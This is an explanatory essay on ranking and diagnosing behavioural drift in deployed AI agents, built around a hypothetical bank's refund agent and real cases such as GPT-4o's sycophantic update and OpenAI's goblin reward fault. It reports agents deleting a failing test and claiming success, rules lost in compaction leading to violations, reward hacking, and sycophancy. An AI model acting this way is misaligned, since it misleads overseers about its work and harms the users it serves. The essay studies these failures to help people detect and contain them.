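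The same worked example contains a mistake. Bajaj weights failures by severity: 3 points for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. A credit service with one critical and one high failure in 100,000 requests therefore scores 5 points, or 0.05 per 1,000, which is 5% of its budget of 1. The paper reports 50% and a warning, so an operator who trusted the example could raise a false alarm.

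Even with correct arithmetic, a shared budget would hide the excess refunds. If the bank rates all four as critical, they add 12 points a day. The wrong answers, at medium severity, add 1,500, so the refunds make up less than 1% of the total. The bank should give unauthorised refunds a separate limit, as *RADE* allows. It should also break the total down by customer group, since 500 extra mistakes a day are a different problem if they all affect people with one type of card.

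### The three changes in a new order

Now suppose another program at the bank reads the first line of each reply, records the decision and closes the case. The agent has moved the decision to the last line, so the program finds nothing to record and every case stays open. The table ranks the three changes by what the bank can observe before it has contained any of them, with an assumed €12 of damage per wrong answer.

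| | Excess refunds | Extra wrong answers | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | €120 a day | €6,000 a day | No case closes |
| Reach | 4 disputes a day | 500 disputes a day | All 10,000 disputes a day |
| Can the bank undo it? | Partly, since the log shows who received too much | Only after finding the wrong cases | Yes, by processing the cases again |
| Speed | Steady | Steady | Complete from the start |
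| Impact and urgency | Small, medium | Major, high | Critical, immediate |
| Priority by consequence | P4 | P2 | P1 |
| Starting priority by class | P1 | P2 | P4 |

Ranking by consequences moves the longer replies from last to first and the excess refunds from first to last, because at €120 a day the bank needs more than a week to lose €1,000. Under the class-based table, the stopped cases would wait behind four small overpayments even with its escalation rule. That rule moves a style change to the capability queue when software misses the decision, but the capability queue starts at P2.

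Reversibility complicates the new order. The bank can process the stopped cases once the program works again, and if that takes an hour, only about 420 customers have to wait. It can't easily correct the wrong answers, because it doesn't know which answers are wrong. A bank that cared most about permanent harm might reasonably rank the wrong answers first.

The priority also depends on whether another team's software reads the first line. If no program does, the longer replies have a small impact and low urgency, and they go back to P4. The engineer on duty may not know whether one does. In one of Bajaj's synthetic cases, for example, a system starts to write longer responses, which take up storage and slow the service for users. Every response is valid and no alert covers length, so the team finds out three weeks later from a backlog of support tickets.

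### Scoring harm that hasn't happened yet

Ranking drift by consequence is difficult because nobody knows the consequences when the alarm sounds. The €12 in the table is a guess. The €120 is more precise but may be more misleading, because it covers only what the agent has done so far, and the payment tool would have allowed much more.

Some scales make this worse by giving weight to harm that has already happened. The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, combines five scores out of ten. One of these, which carries a quarter of the weight, measures the business harm done by the time of the report. A team that finds a fault before it does any damage can therefore give it at most 7.5 out of 10, however dangerous it is.

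The usual reply is to score the worst credible outcome. IT Process Maps' *Checklist Incident Priority*, a guide to ITIL, counts the damage an incident could do before it is resolved as part of its impact. The ITIL glossary counts a failure as an incident even if it has not yet affected the service, and gives the example of one broken disk in a mirror set, where another disk still holds the data. The bank's written limit is somewhat like the broken disk, but it has no backup.

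A rough estimate needs only two numbers:

worst credible loss = loss per action × actions before somebody intervenes

If every dispute ended in a refund €30 over the limit, the bank would lose €12,500 an hour, or €300,000 a day, which is 2,500 times the observed loss. A popular forum post explaining how to get the agent to overpay would be enough to cause this. On this estimate, the excess refunds have critical impact and immediate urgency, so they return to P1.

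Ranking this breach by consequence therefore gives it the same priority, P1, that a class-based scheme assigns at the start. The two approaches would have differed if the payment tool had always rejected unapproved refunds above €105. The worst credible overrun would then have been €5 a dispute, and there would have been much less reason to rank the same broken rule P1, but a class-based scheme would still have had to start it there.

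Almost any change in an agent could conceivably end in disaster, so the word "credible" needs limits. The bank can restrict it to what the agent's tools permit and to the number of requests that arrive before someone can step in. For the longer replies, it needs a list of the programs that read the agent's output. All of this is much easier to collect before an incident than during one.

If the engineer still can't tell, Atlassian's *Incident management process* recommends choosing the higher priority, as does Microsoft's training unit. The University of Alaska Anchorage allows priority to change with the context, so the bank can lower it after measuring the harm.

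The refund estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the overrun stays at €30. When an agent's tools have no upper limit, the responder can't calculate a worst case, which is a good reason to start at P1 and set a limit first.

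## Ranking drift by what caused it

The bank can judge from an estimate of harm how soon to act, but not what to do or who can do it. Suppose the excess refunds began when a colleague edited the agent's prompt. An engineer can restore the old prompt in minutes. If they began when the provider altered the model, the breach and the losses are the same, but nobody at the bank can restore the old model. Some engineers therefore start by asking what changed.

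*The AI Incident Response Playbook* (tianpan.co) warns that adjusting the model or prompt when the fault is in the retrieved data can be worse than doing nothing, because it hides the symptom and leaves the cause in place.

### Five places to look

*The Five-Surface Triage Tree*, a blog post on tianpan.co by the AI practitioner Tian Pan, proposes checking five places in a fixed order, in under five minutes, before anyone studies the prompt. In Pan's example, an engineer is alerted at 2:47 a.m. that an agent is answering customers in the wrong tone. Nobody has released anything for twelve hours, and at 3:31 the engineer is still reading the prompt. The places and checks in the table are Pan's, and the other two columns are illustrative.

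| Place | Check | Containment | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Did anyone release software in the last 24 hours that affects the agent? | Return to the previous release | Software engineers |
| Model | Does the model's name still point to the version that last passed the tests? | Switch to a dated version, if there is one | The provider, for the model itself |
| Prompt | Does the prompt differ from the last good one, in any region? | Restore the last good prompt | Owner of the prompt |
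| Tool | Do the tool's inputs and outputs still have the format the agent was tested with? | Limit the tool, or restore its old format | Whoever runs the tool |
| Data | Has anyone rebuilt the search index, or let its documents go out of date? | Restore the previous index | Data engineers |

This is one person's proposal, and Pan gives no figures showing that it shortens incidents. The categories also vary within the blog. The *Playbook* sorts causes into retrieval, generation, routing and corrupted source data, which puts a changed prompt and a changed model under the same heading. The five-part list suits the bank better because it separates the prompt from the model, which different people control.

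Once the engineer suspects a cause, Pan recommends freezing the versions of everything else. Otherwise a colleague might correct the prompt halfway through the investigation, and the engineer would be comparing two agents that differ in several ways. A freeze preserves evidence but doesn't stop the harm, so the bank still has to contain the fault.

The engineer can then replay a recorded dispute, changing one part at a time. If the agent refunds €100 with the old prompt and €130 with the new one, the prompt change probably caused the difference. According to tianpan.co, this can take ninety seconds, which seems optimistic. Even an unchanged agent varies between runs, so the engineer would need to replay each version several times, and many more times for a rare fault.

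Suppose the bank's checks find three causes. Someone shortened the prompt and moved the €100 limit into a policy document that the agent loads at the start of each dispute. A rebuilt index returns last year's fee schedule, which explains the wrong answers. The longer replies began when the provider updated the model. The bank now needs two of its own staff, the prompt's owner and a data engineer, as well as the outside provider.

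### Keeping a record to compare against

Each check compares the agent with a record of its approved state, but many companies don't keep a good one. AWS uses the term "configuration drift" for an unapproved departure from that state. It can start with a manual adjustment in one environment or an experimental setting that nobody reversed.

AWS recommends storing the approved infrastructure settings as code, so that software can compare them with what is running. Prompts, safeguards and tool permissions need their own versioned store, with a sign-off for every production change and a log of who made it. AWS warns against treating prompt edits as low-risk. At the bank, the edit may have seemed only to shorten the prompt, but a reviewer might have asked why the refund limit was missing.

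AWS also recommends regularly comparing the development, testing and production environments. If the bank's test environment still has the old prompt, the agent will pass every test there while it overpays real customers. Regular comparisons would also catch small differences that build up over months. They can't detect a change inside a rented model, though, because the bank's settings stay the same.

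### When the old model is gone

A model's name may be an alias that points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes aliases that move to each new stable model automatically. OpenAI's *Changelog* records three updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" between August and November 2026, and recommends other models for production use.

Even a model name that is meant to refer to a fixed version may not guarantee identical behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing either name. In its announcement, OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, but didn't mention any way to keep the earlier behaviour. A bank whose prompt compensated for the fault might have seen its agent get worse after the fix.

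Other changes may go unannounced. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a deployed model can change, including further training, compression and a new system prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first piece of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged only large and unusual shifts.

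They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to be stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier shifts, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. A shift in probabilities may also make no practical difference to a refund agent. But the results suggest that an operator can have good reason to suspect a change and still never learn what changed. In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a user asked why the model's answers had become less consistent when their settings had stayed the same since April, and whether Google had replaced the model.

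The monitoring costs roughly 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. It works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't reveal them, so a bank that uses it would have to rely on its fixed test set.

If the provider has replaced the old model, the bank can't roll back to it and the engineer can't replay the dispute on it. The bank can adjust its prompt, send more disputes to staff or switch to another model, but another model needs a new baseline and may bring new faults.

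Choosing a dated version in advance helps for a while. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before closing a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to close in December 2026, 16 months later. Providers may also close older models to new customers. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a bank that wants a fallback model should already be using it.

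This is a good argument for containing a breach at the payment tool, because a limit there works whichever model calls the tool, and the engineer can set the limit before anyone knows the cause.

### Restoring an old prompt

Prompts are easier to restore because the bank owns them. The *Playbook* proposes separate version numbers for the agent's logic, its prompt and policies, its model and its tools, so that an engineer can roll back one without changing the others. The scheme has no version number for retrieved data, although the *Playbook* recommends including the index version in every postmortem. The bank would need to add that number to roll back its faulty fee schedule.

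Conversations already in progress make a prompt rollback harder. If the agent handles each request independently, the next request uses the old prompt. But a fee dispute may run over several messages. If the agent promises a customer €130 under the shortened prompt, and the bank restores the old prompt before the customer replies, the conversation history contains a promise that the agent's instructions now forbid. The agent might go back on the promise, or treat it as a precedent and pay.

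tianpan.co recommends labelling each session with the prompt version it started under. New sessions get the restored prompt, and existing ones finish under the version they began with. The bank would also keep snapshots of the agent's memory, in case the bad prompt has left something harmful there.

Letting old sessions run out works well if the agent is only writing longer replies. But if it is refunding too much, it can keep overpaying until the last old session ends, which may take days if customers are slow to answer. The bank should therefore limit the payment tool first and then let the sessions run out. Some hosted services allow a similar change during a session. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting users replace the tools in a running session of its hosted agents, and changes to custom functions take effect the next time the agent calls the model.

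### Drift that builds up while the agent runs

An agent can change as its conversations and memory grow, even if nobody releases, edits or replaces anything. Pan's claim that every alert traces back to one of the five places is therefore too strong. The *Playbook* itself acknowledges that a rollback doesn't fix gradual drift.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, published in May 2026, describes a form of behavioural drift it calls constraint drift. A safety rule may still appear in the original prompt but no longer control what the agents do. The paper gives five ways this can happen. A summary may omit or blur the rule. Permission to read a file may become permission to edit it when one agent delegates to another. Private data may pass through a tool call or an internal message. A log may record an action without showing who authorised it. A system that learns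 from its results may score better by weakening the rule.

Several of these can occur in the same job. Put together from the paper's examples, a case might go like this:

1. A user asks a group of coding agents to repair a login fault, and forbids them to delete tests or any files outside the login folder.
2. The system summarises the conversation, and the rule about files becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
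3. One agent passes the cleanup to another, along with the summary but not the original rule.
4. The second agent deletes a test that has been failing.
5. The remaining tests pass, and the agents report success.
6. The log shows the deletion but not whether anyone had authorised it.

All five of Pan's checks and a review of the final answer could come back clean. The paper gives some evidence that reviewing final answers isn't enough. It replayed 4,979 recorded multi-agent runs and found forbidden disclosures in 27% of final outputs but in 69% of runs' internal messages. Filtering the final outputs reduced the visible leaks to 3% but didn't change the internal ones. Checking every transfer reduced internal leaks to about 5%. The agents couldn't react to the checks because the runs were replayed, and the study covered only data flow and logging.

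The evidence is better on the loss of rules in summaries. Agents often work for longer than a model's input limit allows, so the surrounding software periodically replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, some routine work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it with the whole conversation in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and zero when it had kept it.

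One of Chen's tasks, a ban on purchases above $100, closely resembles the bank's limit, and violations of it rose by 43 percentage points. The effect also depended on where the rule was stored. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software left intact. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

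This could explain the bank's excess refunds. Shortening the prompt moved the limit from the system message to a document, where a summary can leave it out. Only the longest disputes need a summary, so only a few go wrong. The summarising code may be years old and so would not show up in a search for recent releases.

Replacing the model that talks to customers might do little to stop violations if another model writes the summaries it works from. Chen found that GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when DeepSeek's model had written them. Reinserting the exact rule after every compaction stopped the violations in these tests and used about 47 tokens (short pieces of text).

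Chen ran the tests in a sandbox, used requests designed to conflict with the rules, and deliberately kept the summaries short. Violations fell to 7% when the summaries could be up to 300 words long. The experiment shows how an agent can lose a rule that nobody removed, but the 30% figure is not an estimate for deployed agents.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath describes a broader decline, in which agents gradually get worse at their work over hundreds of interactions. To measure it, Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index made up of twelve measures in four groups:

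ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B

R stands for the consistency of responses, T for the pattern of tool use, C for coordination between agents, and B for a group of measures that includes reply length, new kinds of error and human intervention. Each is an average of three measures, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is perfectly stable. Rath counts an agent as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

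In the paper's main result, drifting systems complete 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative fall of 42%. But all 847 workflows are simulated, and the 342 drift cases from which Rath derived the types of drift are "projected". The figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so the bank can't use them to estimate how often or how fast real agents decline.

The index would also be a poor alarm for the bank. If the size of refunds were the only thing to change, and the measure for tool settings fell all the way to zero, the index would drop only to

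1 − 0.25/3 ≈ 0.92

The excess refunds would never trigger the alarm, because eleven stable measures would hide them, much as a shared failure budget would.

One remedy Rath proposes is compressing the agents' history every 50 turns, which roughly halves drift in the simulation. Chen's experiments suggest this could make policy drift worse unless the software protects the rules. The right treatment for gradual decline therefore depends on whether the agent has kept too much old text or lost an instruction it needed.

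### A rival ranking or a second step

A team that waits for a diagnosis before setting a priority could wait a long time. Anthropic was slow to work out why its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. If the cause lies with a provider that won't discuss its changes, the operator may never find it. Meanwhile, the bank's agent would keep giving 500 extra wrong answers a day.

People who start with the cause can reply that they use it only to determine who should act and how, and that how soon someone must act depends on the class of drift or its consequences. This seems right, because the same provider update could make one agent wordier and another ignore its refund limit, and only the second would justify waking anyone.

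Pan's severity scale supports this reading, because it ranks problems by what happened, without reference to the five places. An unauthorised action gets the top level if nobody can reverse it and the second level otherwise. Wrong answers given without a sign of doubt get the top level by default. On that scale, the bank's wrong answers could outrank its refunds, the reverse of the order the blog's on-call post would give.

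Knowing the cause can still change the priority. A fault in compaction may get worse during long conversations. In Chen's tests, violations rose from none to 78% over four rounds. If the only good fallback is a model that becomes unavailable next week, the bank has to act sooner than the harm so far would require.

Knowing the cause also shows how long the repair will take, which can justify fixing a less costly fault first if its repair is quick. At €12 each, the wrong answers cost €250 an hour. Suppose they will take an engineer 16 hours to fix, and another fault costs €100 an hour but needs only a ten-minute prompt rollback. Doing the rollback first costs about €42, because the wrong answers continue for ten more minutes, while doing it second costs €1,600, because the other fault continues for 16 more hours.

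Until the bank knows the cause, the ticket has no obvious owner, and the prompt, data and model teams may each assume another team owns it. The engineer on duty should keep it, contain the harm at the tool where possible and run the five checks. If they find nothing, the engineer should look at what the agent has summarised or remembered, and the disputes manager should assign an owner within a day, even without a diagnosis.

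## Can changes of style safely wait?

Style drift comes last in the class-based ranking partly by definition, since a change that breaks rules or damages results doesn't count as style drift. This makes the ranking easy to defend in theory, but the engineer on duty sees only that replies have become longer or friendlier, and has to decide whether to leave them until the next release. Whether that is safe depends on how often a change that looks like style turns out to break rules or damage results.

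### Goblins

The best case for waiting comes from OpenAI's models, which put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. In November 2025 users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. A word can still be rare after a 175% rise, and the level didn't alarm anyone at the time.

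Staff looked again when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise. Most of the goblins turned up in conversations with people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions. Per response, it therefore produced

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause lay in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write answers, scores them with reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had a reward signal for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, this signal tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than other answers to the same problem, which nobody had intended.

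OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit didn't stay there. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI explains the spread as a loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain a creature.
2. The model starts to write creatures more often during training.
3. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for a later round of training.
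4. The model learns from those examples and uses the words even more readily.

The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Staff also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They trained each model to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then counted the goblins under other prompts. They repeated this with three other behaviours, which made 120 trained models in all, and measured

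narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Habits learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts mostly did not. In general, the less a prompt shifted the model's internal state from its default, the further the habit spread. The correlation between the size of that shift and how little the habit spread was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

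Mentioning goblins was the harmless behaviour in the experiment. The others included sycophancy, here meaning that the model confirms a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The correlations are averages over all four behaviours, so a training process that lets goblins spread beyond their intended setting might also let a worse behaviour spread, and goblins are much easier to notice. However, the models were much smaller than OpenAI's and learned these behaviours by imitating examples rather than from a reward, so the results don't establish what happened in GPT-5.5.

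OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, that bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query (quoted in Willison, 2026). Taken literally, the class-based scheme would now treat an irrelevant mention of a pigeon as a broken rule and start it at P1.

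OpenAI reports no harm from any of this, and P4 would have been the right priority for the words themselves. But the cause needed an earlier deadline, because OpenAI's next model was already in training with the fault. A company that trains models should finish investigating an odd habit before the next training run starts, even if correcting the habit can wait. A bank that rents the model can't change the training reward, so it can reasonably add a line to its prompt and tell the provider.

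### Fewer words, worse code

Claude Code's prompt change of April 2026 made the agent worse at its job, though it had looked just as harmless. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Staff had tested the line for several weeks, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that results had not got worse on any of the evaluations they ran.

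Users were already complaining about Claude Code, partly because of two earlier changes. While investigating, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested the agent more widely than they had before the release. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the word limit in place, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. If the bank's agent lost three percentage points, it would get 300 more disputes wrong a day.

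The evidence against the prompt line is limited. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary, and a large enough set of evaluations will show a few drops by chance. It also blames the line only in combination with other prompt changes. Still, chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, and withdrawing one line has little downside.

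A word limit on what an agent writes between tool calls may also limit its reasoning, because that text stays in the conversation and the model can draw on it in later steps.

Shorter answers aren't always worse, however. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models beat large ones. When Hakim reran those problems with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, the large models' accuracy rose from 40% to about 66%, while the small ones lost three points. Part of the gain may come from the selection, because Hakim had picked problems on which large models were doing badly. But on questions that require combining several sentences of a passage, the large models fell slightly further behind with the limit.

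A change in length therefore isn't enough to predict whether scores will rise or fall. Finding out requires running the tests, and the Claude Code case suggests running more of them than the team used to approve the change.

### Code that wouldn't run

In 2023, GPT-4 got better at writing code but became nearly useless to software that ran the code exactly as written. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of two models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically. They asked for only code and sent each answer straight to the site. The table gives the share of answers that passed.

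| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, answer as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

The June versions put formatting marks before and after the code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly. A person would hardly notice these marks, but they stop the code from running. GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, up from 26, yet only five of its answers worked as delivered.

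Many people took an early version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (how it responds to a particular prompt), and argues that only the behaviour had changed. It also accepts that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. For triage, the effect on users matters more than this distinction, so code that no longer runs counts as capability drift even if the model has improved.

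Even a very small change of style can cause a failure. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a yes or no in square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter of the answer.

The same update also helped some software. A question-answering agent that the researchers ran, built with the programming toolkit LangChain, matched the reference answers 1.2% of the time with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a layout the toolkit couldn't read. A provider can't know which of its customers' programs a new layout will break or repair, so each operator has to test its own program.

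### The friendlier ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's standard evaluations were generally positive and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it decided to trust the users over the testers.

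Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that trial users were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem.

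By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. OpenAI now described the update as a possible risk to mental health.

A company normally responds this fast to a P1, but the class-based scheme would probably have given the update an initial priority of P4, because test scores had held and nobody had recorded a broken rule. Yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so this was arguably policy drift that no test could detect. OpenAI had been releasing a major GPT-4o update roughly every ten weeks. If it had left the problem for the next one, the fault could have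 remained until July in a service with 500 million weekly users.

The rollback may not have solved the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Anyone who used the March version as a baseline would have missed whatever had already changed by then.

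How much harm the April update did is unknown. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. But those cases come from ChatGPT's use in general, and the update was fully live for only a few days.

OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. This commitment is strong but hard to apply, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about a version that turns out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about most releases, their unease is weak evidence against any one of them.

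OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. Training for one of those personalities later produced the goblins.

### Warmth and wrong answers

The GPT-4o case can't show that a friendlier tone leads to worse answers, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested tone separately in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

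The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a wrong belief. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to three points higher, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warmer models' extra mistakes.

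The more worrying result for triage is that the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A responder who relied on these checks would usually have found no broken rules and no loss of ability, and would have filed the change as style.

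The effect was weaker and less consistent when the researchers only asked for warmth in the system prompt, which is how a bank would probably do it. Ibrahim and colleagues also don't know how the trade-off will appear in deployed products. But even a small effect would matter. If 1,000 of the bank's customers insisted each day on a €12 refund they weren't owed, and a friendlier agent gave in to an extra 11% of them, the bank would pay out €1,320 a day by mistake, eleven times the cost of its excess refunds.

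### What to check before waiting

These cases suggest three checks that an apparent style change should pass before anyone assigns it P4. The priorities in the table are again illustrative.

| Check | What the bank does | If the change fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program read the output? | Runs a sample of new replies through each program and compares what it records with the agent's decisions | Priority depends on what stops working, up to P1 if cases no longer close |
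| Did task scores hold on a broad suite? | Reruns the fixed test set, plus tests of unusual cases such as very long disputes | P2, as capability drift |
| Did advice or agreement with users change? | Presents the same disputes neutrally, then as a customer who insists on a wrong claim, then as one who is upset | P2, or P1 if customers could come to serious harm |

The first check needs more than a search for error messages, because a program may read the new reply, raise no error and record nothing, as in the earlier example where the bank's decision line moved.

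Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also plans to gradually roll out any change that could make the agent less capable. An operator can do all of this for its own edits, but if the provider changes the model without warning, the operator can only run the suite afterwards.

The third check is the one that teams are most likely to lack. The bank can measure

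agreement gap = error rate when customers insist on a wrong claim − error rate when they ask neutrally

Suppose the gap was two points in the approved version and is nine points now. If the fixed test set contains only neutral requests, the score on it may not have changed.

A change should go through this check even if users rate it highly, since trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. A tester's unease is a good reason to run the check early, but the priority should depend on the result.

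The three checks add little work if software runs them, and only when length or tone has moved outside the baseline's normal range. Running them on every new turn of phrase could bring back the alert fatigue that a low priority helps to prevent. People have to build the list of programs and the set of insistent customers once, and then keep both up to date. The goblins would probably have passed all three checks, and could then have waited.

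### How often style drift comes before harm

Nobody appears to have measured how often a change of style precedes harm. Well-known cases can't show this, because people write about a change of style when it is funny or when it goes wrong, and thousands of dull changes in wording may have gone unreported because no harm followed.

Chen and colleagues measured the length of GPT-4's answers alongside its results, which provides a little evidence on this question. On prime-number questions, the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version called almost every number composite. Answers on a medical exam also became shorter, and accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. The LangChain agent's answers became shorter too, but its results improved greatly. On visual puzzles, neither length nor accuracy changed much. In these tests, a change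 in length was a fair sign that something else had changed, but it did not show whether that change was for the worse. The tests cover only one update, which is far too little to base a policy on.

Better data would come from a log of every style change that falls outside the baseline's normal range. Staff would enter each change on the day they notice it, before anyone knows how it turns out. Ninety days later, they would record whether policy drift, capability drift or harm to customers had followed, and whether it had the same cause as the style change. They would also need to count these outcomes among agents whose style hadn't changed. If harm follows 3% of style changes and also occurs in 3% of comparable periods without one, a style change doesn't help predict harm.

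Nobody investigates the changes that the team has decided to leave, so any harm they cause may go unnoticed. The operator could choose one in five of these changes at random and investigate each one fully, however trivial it looks.

The log would also have to be long. Suppose 3% of style changes really do lead to harm. The chance of seeing no harm in 100 of them is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even 100 harmless changes in a row would therefore only just rule out a 3% rate of harmful changes. A bank with one agent might need years to collect that many, but a model provider or a group of operators that pooled their logs could do it much sooner.

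## Can drift be told apart from ordinary variation?

A log of style changes is useful only if staff can recognise them, and the same is true of breaches and wrong answers. Even an unchanged agent varies from run to run, and disputes are harder on some days than others. The amount of evidence the bank needs to call a difference drift depends on the class of drift. The bank can detect the longer replies from a handful of messages, but it needs hundreds of checked disputes to detect the fall in accuracy and thousands to detect the excess refunds.

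### Wrong answers

Suppose the bank measured the agent's accuracy on one sample of disputes at approval and measures it on another today. A statistical test works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, the bank raises an alarm if the answer is below 5%, and makes its samples large enough to catch a real fall of a given size 80% of the time. The number of disputes in each sample is then

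n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

The bank receives 680 disputes in under two hours, but staff have to work out the right answer to each one. If each takes five minutes, checking them all takes 57 hours. Small falls in accuracy are much harder to detect. A fall from 90% to 89% would give 100 more customers a wrong answer every day, and detecting it takes about 14,700 disputes in each sample.

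A fixed test set is cheaper because the bank already knows the right outcomes and can run both versions on the same disputes. The number it needs then depends on how many results flip:

n = 7.84 × (q − d²) ÷ d²

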